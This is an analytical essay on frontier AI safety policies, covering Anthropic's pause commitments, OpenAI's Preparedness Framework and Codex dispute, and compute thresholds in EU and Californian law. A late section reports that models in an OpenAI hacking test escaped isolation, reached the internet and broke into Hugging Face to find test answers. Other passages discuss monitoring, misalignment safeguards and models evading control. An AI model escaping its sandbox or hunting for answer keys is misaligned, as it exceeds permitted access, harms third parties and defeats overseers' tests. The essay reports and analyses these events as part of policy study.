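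If a test signaled danger and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, but it first had to write new tests and update the policy. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because doing so could start a race to the bottom.

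### Looser measurement in 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it loosened the testing requirements. It extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six because the shorter limit had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It dropped the sixfold margin on the grounds that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

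Anthropic (2026), a running log of changes to the policy, includes the company's review of its first year under the original rules. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area of risk, it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than explicitly designing the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. The margin matters much more than the three-day delay, because outsiders who had read the policy would have assumed that the margin existed in every area.

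Anthropic also kept rewording its threshold for AI research, which matters because a model that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers closer. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) split the threshold in two, and the company changed the wording again in 2026.

| Version | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme that has its weights (an early guess at one sign of the fourth level) |
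| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automate entry-level AI research work. Higher threshold: dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as progress in overall AI capabilities |

These wordings require different kinds of evidence. A company can test whether a model does a junior researcher's work by giving it that work. To find out whether AI has doubled the speed of progress, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

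In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards, which were mainly aimed at chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that any model had passed the threshold, but it acted as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. According to Anthropic (2026), the company's announcement of version 3.0, the evidence was still largely inconclusive the following February. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

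The promise worked here even though the threshold was unclear, because the 2024 rules required the company to show that a model was safely below it, so doubt led to more protection. The protection was also manageable, and Anthropic says it put only a reasonable burden on its operations. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, had just made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it.

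Anthropic next had difficulty with the lower threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company wanted. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and contained no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic kept a separate category for models that could sabotage the company from within, the main danger the old threshold was meant to address.

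### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects for such models, log all critical development work and report what it finds. The company wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

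Much of the new policy relies on two kinds of publication. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious ways around Anthropic's safeguards as outsiders had found for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can evidently lead a company to do the work, at least when the company chose a goal it could achieve.

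Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches their level of protection.

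Anthropic is most likely to face a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The policy does not require a delay in that case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under the 2026 rules, uncertainty about competitors removes the obligation to delay, whereas the 2024 rules treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for safeguards.

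The policy makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use this freedom quietly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks, it must set out the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. In version 3.1, Anthropic added a reminder that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that, so the reminder doesn't replace anything the old promise provided.

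Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, which left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expected that meeting it would require help from national security agencies.

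### Competition or measurement

One argument against the revision starts from a 2023 footnote in which Anthropic recognised that rivals might build dangerous models and ruled this out as an excuse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original promise as a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. By 2026, the behaviour of rivals had become the company's main reason for giving up the promise. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developors pressed on. If a company drops a promise just before keeping it would put it at a disadvantage, competitors have little reason to rely on the next one.

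Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also deserves weight. It says that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 the company repeated that a pause by one developer would only change who leads, and proposed a verifiable way for developers in several countries to slow down together. Anthropic also points out that it could have formally kept the old promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. The old policy left those levels largely undefined, so anyone who wants to restore it has to specify what Anthropic would need to do before it could end a pause.

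If perfect tests showed that a new Claude model had passed a threshold whose required safeguards Anthropic could not meet, the old policy would require a pause, and Anthropic's argument about careless rivals would still apply in full. If the tests stayed ambiguous but Anthropic had no close rival, it could add safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025, and wait if they were not ready. It would lose revenue by waiting, but no less careful company would take the lead.

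Anthropic therefore dropped the pause mostly because of competition, though measurement problems played a larger part in its failure to find an alternative. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would move other companies and governments to act together, but "we cannot rule it out" is poor evidence for that purpose. Better tests might not have been enough, given the political climate Anthropic describes. The 2026 policy was meant to escape a measurement problem but creates a harder one, because the duty to delay now depends on rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic can observe far less well than its own.

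The argument from competition also has limits. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Yet by then the company had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it could evidently manage a short delay on its own. An open-ended pause would have been a much larger sacrifice.

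### Two measures of Claude's part in Anthropic's research

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable". Its working test for this is the twofold acceleration in the table above. In version 3.0 of the test, "doubling" could mean doubling the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the speed of AI progress.

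Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. The September card for Opus 5.5 also found that the company had not reached a sustained doubling.

That same month the company released figures that look much more dramatic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* was meant to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. One of its measures, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude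 "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves, which is the subject of the twofold test. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads is a share of working time, and Claude now does this part instantly, with no supervision. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast, well short of a doubling.

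The rest of the work could close the gap, though. About 64% of all the work is at AL3. If Claude's help let people do that part 1.6 times as fast, it would take 40% of the original total time. Adding the untouched 10% brings the total to 50%, so the labour would go twice as fast. The Index does not record how much time Claude saves on each task, so the 26% figure is compatible with a small or large speed-up.

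Even doubling the speed of labour would not double the speed of progress, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and faster researchers do not make the computers faster. The size of this effect is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claimed fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The Redwood essay estimates around fivefold, if "productivity" means that everybody works that many times faster.

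In a simple model, progress speeds up by the labour gain raised to some power *a*, where a smaller *a* means that computing power is more of a bottleneck. If it takes a fortyfold gain to double progress, as Anthropic estimates, then 40^*a* = 2 and *a* is about 0.19. If fivefold is enough, as Redwood estimates, *a* is about 0.43. A real fourfold gain would therefore make progress 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, which is well below the threshold, and 4^0.43 ≈ 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's, which is nearly at it. The fourfold figure is also doubtful, since people who feel four times as productive may be counting extra work that they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

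Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets the twofold test, with some outside scrutiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report, and Anthropic shared unpublished material for that review, including some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. For the Index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and work records of July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor measures such as this one.

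Suppose that in February 2026 Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models once AI doubled the speed of progress. By its own assessment, it would not have had to stop by the end of September. If it had instead promised to stop once Claude led a quarter of the research, it would have had to stop in August. That threshold would have looked distant six months earlier, and a company testing every six months, as the 2024 policy allowed, could have measured Claude's share at under 1% in one test and 26% in the next.

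Anthropic made neither promise. Under its actual policy, passing the twofold test would have called for the security projects and reporting described above, and for a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also applied. In version 3.0, the company suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible. The Index could supply such a threshold, since it gives a number well before AI doubles the pace of progress.

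The share of R&D work led by AI would need a good deal of refinement before it could serve as a trigger for a pause. The share changes with how raters divide and weigh tasks, so a company that had to stop at 25% could stay below the line by choosing a convenient division or a grader reluctant to credit the AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI, and the lack of a standard method across companies. Until developers agree on a method, 26% at another company could mean a quite different amount of automation.

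## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and disputes over what it requires

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause by openly rewriting it. That same month, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required, and then explaining that the requirement was narrower than it appeared. The dispute was over the meaning of a few words in one of the framework's tables.

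### Three categories and two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability only if the ability is measurable and the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021.

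Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. The table simplifies the wording. A "zero-day" exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

| Category | High | Safeguards due at High | Critical |
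|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Security controls; protection against misuse for outside release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Builds zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
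| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the 2024 speed |

At the Critical level in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company left that standard blank in 2025, as the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The rule also requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to install them, although a separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

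OpenAI and Anthropic are far from sharing a metric for AI self-improvement. Both set a threshold based on how much AI speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's is a twofold speedup and OpenAI's is fivefold. A model that made research three times as fast would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's.

### Who decides

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies. The group then judges all the evidence together, so a test score can prompt a decision but does not determine it.

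The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without consulting the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside evaluators take part when they are available and OpenAI thinks a model warrants it.

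*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The chief executive's power to accept the remaining risk supports that conclusion because it qualifies every requirement that comes before it, though the conclusion sounds harsh for a text that uses "require" so often.

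### The exit clause

OpenAI may lower its requirements in one of the three areas if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Its own rules require it to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

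Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The passage on this does not repeat the requirement that OpenAI announce an adjustment.

Suppose two developers both have OpenAI's clause, and that protection can be scored from 0 to 10. If both are at 10 and judge each other's protection accurately, neither has a reason to change its own. If a third company then releases a dangerous model with protection of 3, both may lower theirs to just above 3, since the clause requires them to stay more protective than that company. The least careful company in the field therefore determines how far developers with the clause can lower their protection.

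The outcome is worse if the developers cannot fully see each other's protection. Suppose each sees only 80% of it, because companies keep some security measures secret. The first developer sees its rival at 8 and lowers its protection to about 8. The rival sees 80% of that and drops to about 6.4. The first then drops to about 5.1. After ten such moves, the lower of the two is at about 1, although neither meant to be less careful than the other. OpenAI's conditions, particularly the sharing of information, should slow this decline. But each developer would be comparing its small addition to the overall risk with a baseline that the last relaxation had already raised.

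This can happen even if the clauses differ. One of Anthropic's remaining duties to delay applies only when every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a rival was careless and relaxed its own safeguards, it might no longer be able to make that argument. Anthropic would then be correct that its duty no longer applied.

The argument for exit clauses is that nobody believes a promise a company could not keep unless its competitors did the same. Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. An unconditional promise can also distort measurement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy,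 said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had given in to it. An exit clause gives a developer less reason to fudge its tests and lets outsiders know in advance what would release it from its promise.

This argument is persuasive as long as the exception is narrow and outsiders can see when a company uses it. OpenAI's duty to announce any change helps outsiders see this, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has confirmed a rival's conduct rigorously enough. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of retaliation worked because retaliation hurt the defector. But a careless company may lose little if OpenAI becomes more careless too, and much of the harm would fall on the public.

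### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report on a new programming model. This was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model was the first to pass the preset score on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. On the most realistic of them, a set of multi-step attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model was High but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

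OpenAI described protections against misuse, including automatic monitoring and identity checks for some users. The Midas Project alleged that the protections against misalignment were missing. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and, as a result, state law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The framework's safeguards for a High cyber model include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which is the only condition in that entry. In the next column, which describes the risk, a sentence beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" states that a model able to evade OpenAI's monitoring and isolation might undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those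 needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguard. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards were required regardless of autonomy. It said it had meant to require them only for models with both abilities, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

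The critics have the better reading of the text. A separate table lists possible responses to long-range autonomy, and one is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement already depended on autonomy, it would add very little to that response. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Making the cyber requirement depend on autonomy, as OpenAI does, is still a sensible policy, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control. Although a reader could have inferred that purpose from the risk column, the company could have stated the condition in the requirement itself.

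OpenAI's reading also raises the question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had shown none on substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. In the system card, however, OpenAI concedes that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove that the model could run a serious attack alone, but it makes it hard to assume that it could not. OpenAI treated its doubt about autonomy as a reason to do without safeguards, even though it had treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason for them.

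The point mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have the missing safeguards. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the report the framework requires. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have tried to meet the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy, an argument the framework accepts, but it would have needed robust tests that it did not have. The two readings therefore differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof.

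A numerical threshold might not have prevented a dispute like this, because a company can still contest which models the threshold covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming.

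### What California's law adds

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, which made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

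Before the law, a company that relied on a convenient reading of its own framework risked only some goodwill. Now the attorney general can dispute that reading and seek a penalty. The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size: Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and says investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. An official finding that a company had broken its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

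This gives companies a reason to remove ambiguities before a release. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because they can be penalised only for what they have written down. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law. Gallagher found it much thinner than the company's main policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document's top cyber tier matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but omits the explicit requirement to halt development. OpenAI instead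 promises "appropriate" measures and commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It implies that development should also continue only while the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The new document also omits the requirement at the centre of the Codex dispute, protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

The Midas Project's complaint in February treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. A similar complaint today would have to address OpenAI's statement that its legal framework is a different and vaguer document. A law that punishes broken promises has so far encouraged two leading developers to try to keep their more detailed promises outside its reach. Gallagher also gives the case for leaving companies this freedom. Policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define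 the best standards.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, specifically to stop models from getting around internal security controls. If legislators agreed, the law would cover much the same danger as the requirement that OpenAI had read narrowly six months earlier.

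### From Hugging Face to Astra

In the meantime, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their isolated environment to the outside, and moved between machines until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model, and a more capable unreleased model both took part.

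Nolan (2026) quotes three specialists who thought OpenAI's models met, or appeared to meet, the Critical threshold. The threshold's wording again left room for doubt. Johnston noted that exploits "of all severity levels" might include deeper flaws than the models had used, such as ones that give control of the core of an operating system. The alternative test requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, and it is open to dispute how new the attack was and how well defended the target was. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It later said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, without separately classifying the unreleased model.

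The incident also undercut OpenAI's position on autonomy. Models that had reportedly operated on their own for days seemed to have the ability that GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to lack, so the misalignment safeguards would be required even under OpenAI's reading of the framework. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and internal use in which models had access to tools.

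OpenAI acted much faster on GPT-6 Astra, its next major model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company tightened the isolation of test environments and the protection of Astra's weights, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

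OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later, when many Astra projects were still on hold. The threshold was only part of the reason for the changes, because some of the new measures, and the training pauses of that summer, were also responses to the Hugging Face attack. The expansion of monitoring is easier to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its strongest models with tools, and after 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it covers, which is a substantial amount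 to commit because of a possibility it could not rule out.

OpenAI did not quite follow its framework, which requires it to halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards. It halted only the work that fell short of its strengthened controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the safeguards standard the framework requires, or that a model that is only possibly Critical does not trigger the full rule. But neither August post described the controls as a Critical standard, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it was similarly unsure whether that model had reached the High threshold. In 2025 it had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but as of 18 August 2026 the update was still only planned.

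On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, then released it with its strongest cyber functions restricted. The framework permits this. OpenAI may sell a Critical model once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently, and limiting access to trusted users is one of the safeguards listed. The framework does not specify which functions to restrict, who counts as trusted, or how much remaining risk is too much. The threshold made OpenAI slow down and spend money on security while it was still unsure what Astra could do, but it left the chief executive to set the terms of public release, subject to the board.

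## Training compute as a common threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their thresholds in words, and each company interprets its own. Governments wanted a threshold they could apply uniformly to every developer, and they chose training compute. The White House pledge of July 2023 covered models "more powerful" than the frontier but gave no measure of power. Three months later, an executive order by President Biden used training compute as the measure, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had just begun to schedule its own tests by effective compute, so governments and at least one leading developer were using closely related measures.

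### Why compute came first

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on this. Companies book computing power well ahead, so they can know early that a model will exceed a compute threshold, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding out. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and by then the model could be stolen.

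Compute is also a single number that rises with both model size and the amount of training data, so one threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. The Commission thought it infeasible to list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do. It called compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

Finally, chips are physical, so inspectors could count them much as they count centrifuges. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on the compute a training run used. The American order also required companies to report very large computing clusters.

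| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A published safety framework, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
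| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it | In force since August 2025, with penalties since August 2026 |

The EU uses a second, much lower compute threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that this threshold rose from a proposed 10^22 operations to 10^23. The Commission had noticed that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and non-profits doing research, and it did not think the law should cover such models. Setting a compute threshold therefore still requires officials to decide whom to regulate.

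### Estimating a training run

For many language models, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the model's learned numbers. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

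People can still misapply this formula, because many large models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the formula needs the number of active parameters. Suppose the model above has 4 × 10^11 active parameters out of 1.6 × 10^12. Someone who used the total would get 1.44 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that California's law applied. The European Commission defines the formula's parameter count as total parameters, but offers the formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

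A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 52 days, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Agreement between the two methods is a useful check that evaluators usually can't get from two tests of biological knowledge.

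The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the company judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold in good faith. This error is small compared with how much the meaning of the number changes over time.

### The same ability for fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train can be matched two years later with a ninth of that, or 4 × 10^24. The later model falls below both thresholds, even though it is just as capable.

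Nobody knows the rate well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to the example.

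| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed two years later | Time until the ability falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 26 months |
| 3-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| 4-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using data that end in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason at length. The range could therefore be too high or too low for the abilities that worry governments now. But even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold loses its original meaning in little more than two years, and European lawmakers agreed on theirs in 2023.

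Companies also keep building bigger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them than intended. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass 10^25, which was meant for the few most advanced. Raising the threshold would spare the developers of unremarkable models, but it would also let through more efficient models that are equally dangerous. The previous July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

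The European Commission can change the compute threshold without reopening the whole AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold as a priority for that year. Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a new figure. Companies like predictable rules, but a compute threshold goes out of date if it stays fixed.

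### What counts as training

If two developers share a compute threshold, they also have to agree on which operations to count. The AI Act refers to everything done to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission turned this into a general rule, with exceptions, that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
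|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
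| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The general rule covers it because it updates parameters. Generating the attempts can also use a great deal of compute, and on a natural reading this counts too, because the model learns from the attempts. The compute used to train a separate model that grades the attempts does not count. California's definition is more explicit and names both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

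*Synthetic data* is material that an AI model writes for another to learn from. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. This is sensible, because it could not have found the ten without making the rest. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, which may be impossible to tell apart from ordinary text on the internet. In principle, a company could reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data, but it probably won't, because its competitors could then use the data too.

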